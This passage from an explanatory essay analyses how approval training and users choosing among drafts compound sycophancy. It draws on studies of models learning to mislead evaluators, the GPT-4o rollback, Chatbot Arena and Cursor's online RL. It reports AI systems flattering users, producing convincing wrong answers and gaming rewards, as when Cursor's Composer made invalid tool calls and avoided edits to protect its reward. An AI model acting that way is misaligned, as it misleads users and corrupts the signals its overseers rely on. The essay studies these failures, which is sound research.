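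The nurse's judgement has variance 2, so her pick among four trained drafts raises it by 1.03 × √2, or 1.46. Half of that increase comes from quality and half from first-sight error.

| Stage | Quality | First-sight error | Imitation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| After training and the user's pick | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.15 |
| After training and the reward model's pick | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

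Only the error that both stages share accumulates. Quality also rises, and more so when the nurse chooses than when the reward model does, because she wastes none of her selection on imitation error.

In this linear model, the nurse sharing the raters' errors doesn't reduce quality. If her misjudgements were as large as theirs but unrelated, quality would still reach 1.88, and she would overrate the draft she chose by only 0.73 instead of 1.88.

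Whether the user shares the raters' error starts to matter for quality when each increase in the misleading trait does more damage than the last. Agreeing with the user is a plausible example, since some encouragement does little harm but advice that endorses everything is useless. Suppose each draft has some substance, which everyone values correctly, and some agreeableness, which raters and user both mistake for quality. Agreeableness is measured from the original generator's average, and true quality is substance minus half the square of agreeableness, so too little agreement also hurts. The table compares this with a case where the nurse overvalues a different trait, such as confidence, that does the same kind of damage.

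| Selection | Quality gain if both overvalue the same trait | Quality gain if they overvalue different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Pick alone | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.24 | 1.08 |

The gains from training and live choice add when their errors are separate. If the live user repeats the errors of the training signal, each selection helps by itself, but the two together do worse than either alone.

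The real distributions need not be normal. As explained earlier, the gain in score from best-of-n equals the covariance between the score and the factor by which selection makes each draft more or less likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the same formula gives the change in the average of any other trait, and that it also holds for a tilt. (Sycophancy is the field's term for affirming what a user believes or wants even when it is wrong.) For the nurse's pick, the covariance is over the trained generator's drafts, ranked by her judgement. A trait that training has increased will increase again only if it still makes her more likely to pick a draft.

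For a yes-or-no trait, training may leave little for the user's choice to increase. Suppose training has raised the share of drafts that agree with the user from 50% to 95%. A user who picks an agreeing draft whenever at least one of four agrees gets agreement 94% of the time from the original generator and practically always from the trained one. Her choice adds 44 points before training and at most 5 after it. But a user who wants to hear the other side finds a dissenting draft among four 94% of the time before training and only 19% of the time afterwards.

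### Do reward models and people fall for the same things?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 human comparisons of the kind used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, then fitted a model to predict the human choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

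They then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who saw the explained corrections also preferred the truth overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This is fairly direct evidence of a shared error. However, the agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates.

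Even when training and live choice both favor agreement, selection does not always make answers more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, some kinds of sycophancy became rarer, including repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Repeating that kind of mistake became more common during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. The reward model's scores depend on many things besides agreement, and which of them decides the selection depends on the candidate answers and the requests. When Sharma and colleagues prefixed each dialogue with a request for truthful answers, the reward model consistently picked less sycophantic ones.

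Shapira and colleagues found a similar split between requests. They had a model write 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, the answer selected by best-of-n became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. A live user who shared the raters' tastes would therefore make sycophancy worse on a large minority of questions and reduce it on the others.

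Live users may also share training raters' bias toward assertive answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people give assertive answers higher quality scores, and that RLHF may have increased the assertiveness of Meta's Llama 2 more than its quality. This evidence is preliminary because the comparison model had a different base, and assertive answers may sometimes actually be better.

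Not everything that looks like a trained tendency to seek approval comes from approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of models through 13 checkpoints. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint after further training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on examples. Whatever its source, this tendency makes live selection easier. If the nurse dislikes a warning about her savings, she can object and probably get a different answer without pressing "regenerate".

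### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge model outputs from before and after training. The researchers knew which outputs were correct. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computer science students had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators saw one output at a time and didn't know which version of the model had produced it.

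| Task and training signal | Rise in overall approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three conditions. Depending on the condition, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

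The programming results give a rough estimate of how much error people share. Evaluators' verdicts correlated 0.49 with true correctness and 0.63 with one another. If two evaluators' verdicts had only correctness in common, a linear model would predict a correlation between them of 0.49², or 0.24. The other 0.39 is shared error, which accounts for about half of the variance that correctness doesn't explain. The training signal, which rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, correlated 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, so it predicted a person's judgement almost as well as another person did.

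Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the code produced much of the effect. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the stories at all. The model could not learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment, so the original decline also depended on something besides the missing text.

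The objection is strong for the story questions, though Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the human study. It is weaker for programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. They had the whole story but still approved most of the wrong answers because three minutes was not enough to check them, so extra information does not protect a user who doesn't use it.

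The nurse's question may resemble the faulty setup more than the repaired one. The people who rated advice about changing jobs could not know how the move turned out, and the reward model had no information about it either, so training could reward how convincing a case for moving was, but not whether it was correct.

Wen and colleagues didn't let anyone choose among several outputs, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of how well such a choice would have worked. Chandna and colleagues found that about 35% of the starting model's programs were correct. Combining that figure with the evaluators' overall error rates, 31.3% before training and 45.7% after, suggests that evaluators approved about 66% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones before training, and 58% and 48% afterwards. If a user judged four programs at these rates and picked at random from those she approved, or from all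 four if she approved none, her chance of getting a correct program would rise from 35% to about 51% before training, but only to about 39% after it.

So live choice would still help, but by about 4 points instead of 16. This estimate treats the four programs as independent, although attempts at one problem often share a mistake. It also takes its false-approval rates from problems that both versions got wrong. The drop from 16 points to 4 comes entirely from the evaluators' weaker ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. The narrowing of the drafts discussed in the previous section doesn't contribute, since the calculation gives both generators the same mix of correct and wrong programs.

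### People with a stake in the answer

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators extra for correct judgments, whereas the nurse has her own hopes about the move. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people in a position more like hers. In their live experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or did not.

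Participants rated the affirming model's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so being less willing to apologize does not prove that the advice was worse. In a companion experiment, 804 people read dilemmas in which a crowd had already judged the protagonist to be wrong. Affirmation reduced their willingness to make amends by 28%.

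These results suggest that people who seek advice like what raters like. Some of the harm also appears too late for anyone to include it in a rating. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms users' views with a neutral one and reports a gradual effect on users' dealings with other people.

But people who prefer flattery to criticism may not want ever more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. Three had instructions, ranging from a strict preference for accuracy to almost unconditional agreement, and the fourth had none. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions.

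| Version | Correct answers when a user keeps objecting | Result with users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | No significant difference from uninstructed |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | No significant difference from uninstructed |

Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the uninstructed one. Approval seems to stop rising at about the level of agreement that ordinary training already produces. If so, the nurse's pick would do little to increase flattery and would mainly remove the occasional blunt draft, which may be the one she most needs to read.

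Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed small differences. The accurate version was also terser and less warm, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. Each participant used only one version, and someone who sees four drafts side by side may notice differences they would miss in a single conversation. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. An automatic grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so the more agreeable feedback did no measurable harm on this easy task.

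Some users notice flattery and discount it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects reactions from ChatGPT users, some of whom complained that feedback from a system that would validate any position had become meaningless, while others said its validation had benefited their mental health. In the linear model, a user who counts agreeableness against a draft as strongly as others count it in favor would undo part of training's effect, and her pick would lower agreeableness from 1.15 to 0.43 while still raising quality to 1.88.

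### What the user knows and the raters did not

A rater who reads the nurse's question knows nothing about her partner's job prospects or how well she sleeps after night shifts. A fourth part of the model, with variance 1, can represent how well a draft fits the user's circumstances. This fit counts towards quality and the nurse can judge it, but the training score doesn't include it. In the earlier example where agreeableness did increasing damage, her pick lowered the trained generator's quality by 0.25. With personal fit included, her pick raises quality by 0.41. Training has not reduced the variation in personal fit, so she can still select for it when the drafts' general merits have converged.

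Training on pooled comparisons can also go wrong when users want different things. Suppose four nurses compare a draft that favors moving with one that favors staying. Three would be better off by one point with the first, while the fourth, whose partner cannot leave, would be better off by five points with the second. In the Bradley–Terry model, each of the three prefers the first draft 73% of the time and the fourth almost never does. The first draft therefore wins 55% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher reward, although the second would serve the four nurses better by half a point on average. If each nurse could choose for herself, the fourth would nearly always avoid this error by choosing the second draft.

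Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define an alignment method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any model could give its users and the average utility the trained model gives them. For RLHF and direct preference optimization, distortion can grow exponentially with how sharply users' comparisons respond to utility, and under some ways of sampling the comparisons it has no upper limit. *Nash learning from human feedback* keeps distortion to about half the value of that sharpness, the lowest limit any method can guarantee. These worst cases don't measure how badly typical users fare, but they show that training on approval may not satisfy users even on average.

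The comparisons a user makes while choosing are also new evidence, so the limit set by the number of training comparisons does not apply to her. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) tests a method that uses a person's own comparisons of responses to find a language model that suits them. In two blinded studies with 51 participants, users rated the model it found about as highly as, or higher than, one chosen by a rival method that ignored cost. The advantage grew as people's aims became harder to state in advance. But the participants supplied the ratings, so the studies can't distinguish a better fit from a more appealing style.

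Having a stake in the question may also make the user's judgement worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most biased towards agreement when they wrote the prompt themselves, because the views in it are then their own. Live users always write their own prompts, whereas the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study had no attachment to the misconceptions they read about. If the conjecture is right, the nurse is more prone to first-sight error of this kind than independent raters are, though she also has more relevant knowledge. Her knowledge probably matters most when drafts differ on practical points she can check, such as the rent, and her bias when they differ mainly in how far they endorse a decision she has half made.

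### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy did not evaluate human perception. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues already made that claim too broad, but it holds for the question here. No published experiment appears to have compared approval-trained and untrained generators, let users choose among several outputs from each, and scored the chosen outputs by an independent measure of quality. Wen and colleagues came closest, using both generators, human judges and known answers, but they did not let people choose among outputs. Cheng and colleagues and Naveed and Fain studied live users, but they changed a model's behavior by instruction or other adjustments instead of comparing it before and after approval training, and they offered users no drafts to choose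 from.

Such an experiment would compare one model before and after training on approval. People would bring questions whose answers can be checked later, see four drafts from one of the two versions without knowing which, and choose the one they liked best. An answer key or a panel of experts with ample time would score all four drafts. The benefit of choosing is the score of the chosen draft minus the average score of the four. A smaller benefit for the trained version would mean that the selections saturate in quality, and a negative benefit would mean that choosing had become harmful.

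Scoring the unchosen drafts saves much effort. If half the drafts are correct and the requests are independent, about 300 choices per generator would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in the benefit. Comparing chosen and random drafts from separate groups of users would take nearly 800 outputs in each of four groups.

A smaller benefit from choosing could mean that training had made the drafts too similar or that it had made their faults harder to see. The score of the best of the four drafts shows how much the user could have gained by choosing. If the trained drafts are alike in quality, even a perfect judge gains little. To tell whose errors matter, the researcher could have the reward model and an outside rater pick from the same four drafts as the user. If only the reward model chose badly from the trained drafts, the cause would be imitation error. If the reward model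 and the rater both chose badly but the user chose well, her own knowledge would have protected her. If all three chose badly, they would probably share the error.

Questions like the nurse's would need a different design because they have no answer key. Following up a year later would show only how the draft she acted on turned out, not what would have followed from the other three. The researcher would have to give some users a random draft and others their favorite, then compare how the two groups fared.

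## What have deployed products shown, and what happens when users' picks become training data?

In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users to train a new version of its GPT-4o model, then relied on users' ratings again when deciding to release it. The new version reached all users on April 25, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Approval acted at both stages, but neither stage involved a user choosing among drafts as the nurse does.

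### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

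Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares responses to two versions of a product. Such tests track thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage. The users seemed to like the new version. The model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and released it. By the Sunday after the launch, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

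The A/B test probably added little selection of its own, because the only options were to keep the old version or adopt the new one. More importantly, it was a poor check on the training. If training raises approval by one point, A/B ratings rise by about one point whether the answers have become more useful or just more flattering. A test with the same first-sight error as the training signal will pass both kinds of change.

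How much the thumbs ratings contributed is unclear, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have added to the sycophancy. It didn't publish the weight of the new signal or the size of the shift. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. User feedback also helped expose the problem within days, so the case shows only that a small test of users' immediate reactions missed the flattery, not that people can't recognize it.

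### Choosing a version by public vote

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using data on about 2 million votes. They found that some companies entered several unreleased variants of a model, compared the scores in private and could publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants that Meta entered between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google entered in the same period.

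Here the voters judge, but the company selects among versions of its own model. Its choice affects every later answer at once, so it cannot take the warmest draft for the nurse and the bluntest one for somebody else. The effect on any one answer also tends to be small. Arena scores follow the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of one of their own models, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point lead means the better variant wins about 55% of votes between the two. By contrast, if the nurse picks the best of four drafts by a fixed score, her pick beats a random draft from the same generator 80% of the time by that score, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points.

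How much a company gains by testing many variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replies that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the bias fades as new votes come in. It adds that any company may test as many variants as the system has room for.

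The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defense, distinguishes choosing a variant that voters prefer from choosing one that was lucky in its votes. Arena's figure covers only luck, and a rough calculation supports it. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 equally good variants exceeds its true score by about 14 points on average. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck could easily explain the 17-point gap.

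According to the technical note, part of a benchmark's job is to help a company find the variant that voters prefer. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the leaderboard's operators likewise called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models to suit millions of people's preferences. That is true if the voters judge well, but a variant's score reflects the voters' first-sight error as well as quality and luck. New votes average out the luck but not the first-sight error, because they come from the same kind of voter making the same kind of quick judgement.

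Companies can also train on the data they collect from the site. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt visitors send to that model, so it can collect more prompts by entering more variants. In the researchers' test, entering three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test how useful such data are, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times on mixtures that differed only in their share of Arena conversations. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

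| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, while general knowledge fell slightly. Arena objects that a language model, not people, judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment also can't show whether the model learned what voters like or just had practice with the requests that visitors tend to send, many of which recur from month to month. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final scores, so the audit shows that companies could select twice on the same votes, but not how much any company gained from it. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

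### Five rounds of picks

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in GPT-4o's training came from people already using ChatGPT. If a company keeps retraining on such feedback, each model learns from what users liked about the one before, and the effects of selection accumulate.

Suppose every user sees four drafts and picks the best by the same score, and the company retrains the generator until each draft it produces is like one of those picks. The numbers of options multiply, as shown earlier for two stages, so five rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 4⁵, or 1,024, original drafts. The table is for normally distributed scores and gives approval in standard deviations of the original scores. The last two columns use the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with the same invented values as before, b = 0.35 for an early peak and b = 0.2 for a late one.

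| Round | Equivalent original drafts | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in approval | Gain in true quality, early peak | Gain in true quality, late peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 0.36 | 1.25 |

Approval saturates, since the fifth round adds less than half as much as the first. With the early peak, true quality falls from the third round on, and the seventh round would erase the whole gain. With the late peak, true quality is still rising after five rounds and would start to fall in the sixth.

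The company would have trouble noticing this in an A/B test. Each generator reproduces the users' pick of four drafts from its predecessor, so users prefer its drafts to its predecessor's in 80% of comparisons. That figure is the same in every round, including the rounds that lower true quality, so a company that released each version because users preferred it to the last would keep releasing new ones.

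Real users don't pick so consistently. Suppose they choose among many drafts and are more likely, but not certain, to pick higher-scoring ones, with inverse temperature λ. Retraining on their picks then multiplies each draft's probability by exp(λ·score) and rescales. After t rounds the factor is exp(tλ·score). If scores are normally distributed, this reweighting leaves their spread unchanged, so average approval rises by the same amount each round and doesn't saturate.

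A weak preference is enough to cause trouble. Take the earlier example in which users count agreeableness as if it were quality, while true quality is substance minus half the square of agreeableness. Let λ be 0.25, so that a draft one point more appealing than another wins only 56% of the time. Each round raises average substance and average agreeableness by 0.25, and approval by 0.5. After t rounds, true quality has changed by

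0.25t − (0.25t)²/2

It peaks at 0.5 above its starting value after four rounds, returns to that value after eight, and falls to 1.5 below it after twelve.

Users' new picks, like any fresh labels, give a reward model's imitation error less chance to build up, but first-sight error still builds up with each round of training on those picks.

### A theorem about retraining on picks

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from a real product. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four images for each request, and the user asks for a larger copy of her favorite. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, consists of images that users enlarged this way. Here users do choose among outputs, as the nurse does, and their picks then become training data.

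The theorem assumes that users see K independent outputs and pick one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a fixed reward shared by all users. It also assumes that the developer trains the next generator only on the picks, and that the new generator reproduces their distribution exactly. Finally, it assumes that the reward has an upper limit r* and that the original generator sometimes produces outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to it.

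Let w stand for e^r. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of w by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(w) / e^(r*)

One short way to derive this uses only the K outputs that a single user sees:

1. The user picks each output with probability w divided by the sum of all K values. The expected w of her pick is therefore the sum of the squares divided by the sum.
2. Let m be the mean of the K values and v their variance around m. The sum of the squares is K(m² + v) and the sum is K·m, so the expected w of the pick is m + v/m.
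3. Since m cannot exceed e^(r*), this is at least m + v/e^(r*).
4. Averaged over all users, m equals the generator's average w, and v equals (K − 1)/K times the generator's variance of w. That gives the bound.

The average of w can't rise above e^(r*), so its gains must shrink to zero, and so must the variance. In the limit, every output has the highest reward. If the original generator produces such outputs with positive probability, the final generator produces only those, in their original proportions. The spread can stay constant in the normal example because a normal distribution has no upper limit.

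Suppose half of an assistant's drafts encourage the user, and users prefer an encouraging draft two times out of three when they see one of each kind. If users choose among four drafts at a time and the company retrains the assistant on their picks, the share of encouraging drafts rises from 50% to 63%, 74%, 83%, 89% and 94% over five rounds. A nurse who wanted a cautious opinion would find at least one cautious draft among her four 94% of the time at the start, but only 23% after five rounds.

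The number of options, K, limits how fast this can go. Each round can make an output at most K times as likely, so with four options, five rounds can make it at most 1,024 times as likely. This limit holds even if users always pick the best option. With unlimited options, there is no such limit, and t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty of 1/t per nat. The loop then acts as preference training even if the developer never builds a reward model or intends to optimize for approval.

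Ferbach and colleagues also consider a developer who mixes the picks with data from a fixed source, such as real photographs or outputs from the original generator. Let λ now be the amount of picked data for each unit of fixed data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the generator's KL divergence from the fixed source never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The bound holds because selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K, while the fixed data pull it back each round. If no output is more than M times as likely as in the fixed source, then after the next round none is more than (1 + λKM)/(1 + λ) times as likely. Over repeated rounds, this limit settles at M = 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), whose logarithm is the bound. For four options, the guarantee requires picks to make up less than a quarter of the data. If they make up a sixth, the divergence stays below 0.92 nats however long the loop runs. The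 other data must come from a fixed source. If the developer instead mixes the picks with unselected outputs from the latest generator, the loop runs more slowly but reaches the same end point as with picks alone.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 picked by simulated users. When these users preferred images that a classifier labeled as airplanes, the generator's output collapsed towards airplanes over ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This reward didn't target any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, so the class proportions became increasingly uneven. When picked images made up only a third of the training data and the rest were real photographs, the classes stayed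 roughly balanced and the reward rose before levelling off.

The rewards in these experiments were scores from a program, and no people took part. The theorem is also about approval, since it proves that retraining maximizes whatever people select for. This improves true quality only as far as their picks track it. Ferbach and colleagues don't show that an image model trained on JourneyDB has become less varied.

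### When users disagree or cheat

A single reward shared by everyone is the least realistic assumption. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) takes up the case in which the people who select have different preferences. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a fraction m of users prefer encouraging drafts by two to one, the rest prefer cautious drafts by two to one, and everyone chooses among many drafts. If the share of encouraging drafts is p, the share after the next round is

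m × 2p/(1 + p) + (1 − m) × p/(2 − p)

Setting this equal to p gives a stable mixture at p = 3m − 1 whenever m lies between one third and two thirds. If the two groups of users are equally large, the generator settles at half encouraging and half cautious drafts. If 60% of users favor encouragement, 80% of drafts end up encouraging. If more than two thirds do, cautious drafts disappear, even though up to a third of users prefer them.

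Some users may also pick dishonestly, for example to damage a competitor's product. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulates such picks on CIFAR-10. Adding real photographs moved the output closer to the distribution of real images, but a limited number of them did not protect the generator from the dishonest picks. The upper bound from Ferbach and colleagues still holds when users pick dishonestly, if picks are rare enough, because it depends only on how much a choice among K options can shift probabilities. The bound limits how far the generator moves but not the direction.

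### Code completion

Programmers who use the code editor Cursor are part of such a loop. Cursor's Tab model predicts the user's next edit and may suggest it, and the user accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on which suggestions people accept. Deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours, so Cursor can repeat the loop a dozen times a day. Each step changes the model far less than a full round in the calculations above, where the generator learned to reproduce the picks exactly.

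The user doesn't choose among several suggestions. She accepts or rejects one, and the model also has the option of showing nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%.

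GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, applied a similar threshold outside the model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 finding that it scored suggestions with a small separate model and hid those that scored below 15%. They guess that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion. Copilot's filter selected among suggestions live, before the user did, whereas Cursor trained its model to make that selection itself.

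The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed if both figures refer to the same amount of use. The model seems to have improved mainly by withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. This interrupts users less, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code got better or worse.

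Acceptance rates can also be misleading. GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but *The road to better completions* reports that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. By its own figures, a later model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained by reinforcement learning had favored long completions too much and padded them with comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

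Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, edits by the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the increase in satisfaction.

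Composer twice learned to exploit flaws in its reward. It has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

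Both of these flaws lay in how Cursor turned people's behavior into a reward, so they resemble imitation error, and the company could correct them by recording that behavior better. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulations, because real users want their work done and will complain, which is plausible for faults that users notice. Code that looks right and fails later is a different problem, because the user accepts it without complaint. Counting edits that stay in the code catches some of these cases, but most interactions are short, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon for the reward to reflect a bug that surfaces the following month.

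## How can the two selections be kept from stacking?

A developer who expects users to choose among drafts can train less, train on a different signal, or change what users choose from. Researchers have tested most of these measures at only one stage, so their effect on the two selections together has to be calculated rather than measured.

### One budget for both stages

In the earlier example with an early peak (a = 1, b = 0.35), true quality is highest at about 20 original drafts. When both stages use the same score, their numbers of options multiply, so the developer can divide 20 by the number of drafts users will see. If users will see four, the developer would stop at best-of-5.

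| Training stops at | Quality gain, first draft | Quality gain, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Best-of-11 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Many users take the first draft, and stopping at best-of-5 gives them 0.62 when they could have had 0.71. If half of the users take the first draft and half choose among four, stopping at about best-of-11 gives the highest average. When both stages use exactly the same score, users who do choose get the same result whichever stage does more of the selecting. But the nurse knows things about her own life that the raters didn't, which is a reason to leave more of the selecting to her.

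Real budgets are much harder to set, because the developer doesn't know where the peak is and can't easily tell how many drafts a user has considered. She may regenerate, reword her request or object until the answer changes. Setting the budget in nats doesn't solve the problem, since a limit that suits one reward model may be quite wrong for another. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and had a larger model compare the results with summaries written by people. A model trained with a KL penalty ended 9 nats from its starting point and won 40.2% of comparisons. Without the penalty, a model trained with the same reward model ended 193 nats away and won 7.2%. A third, trained with a more cautious reward model and no penalty, ended 114 nats away but won 40.8%, about as many as the first.

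A safer method is to test the whole process. At each stage of training, the developer generates four drafts per request, lets people choose one, and has someone score the chosen drafts for true quality. The developer stops training when the chosen drafts stop improving, even if single drafts are still getting better. This works for questions with checkable answers, but the nurse's question doesn't have one.

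### Training with the pick in view

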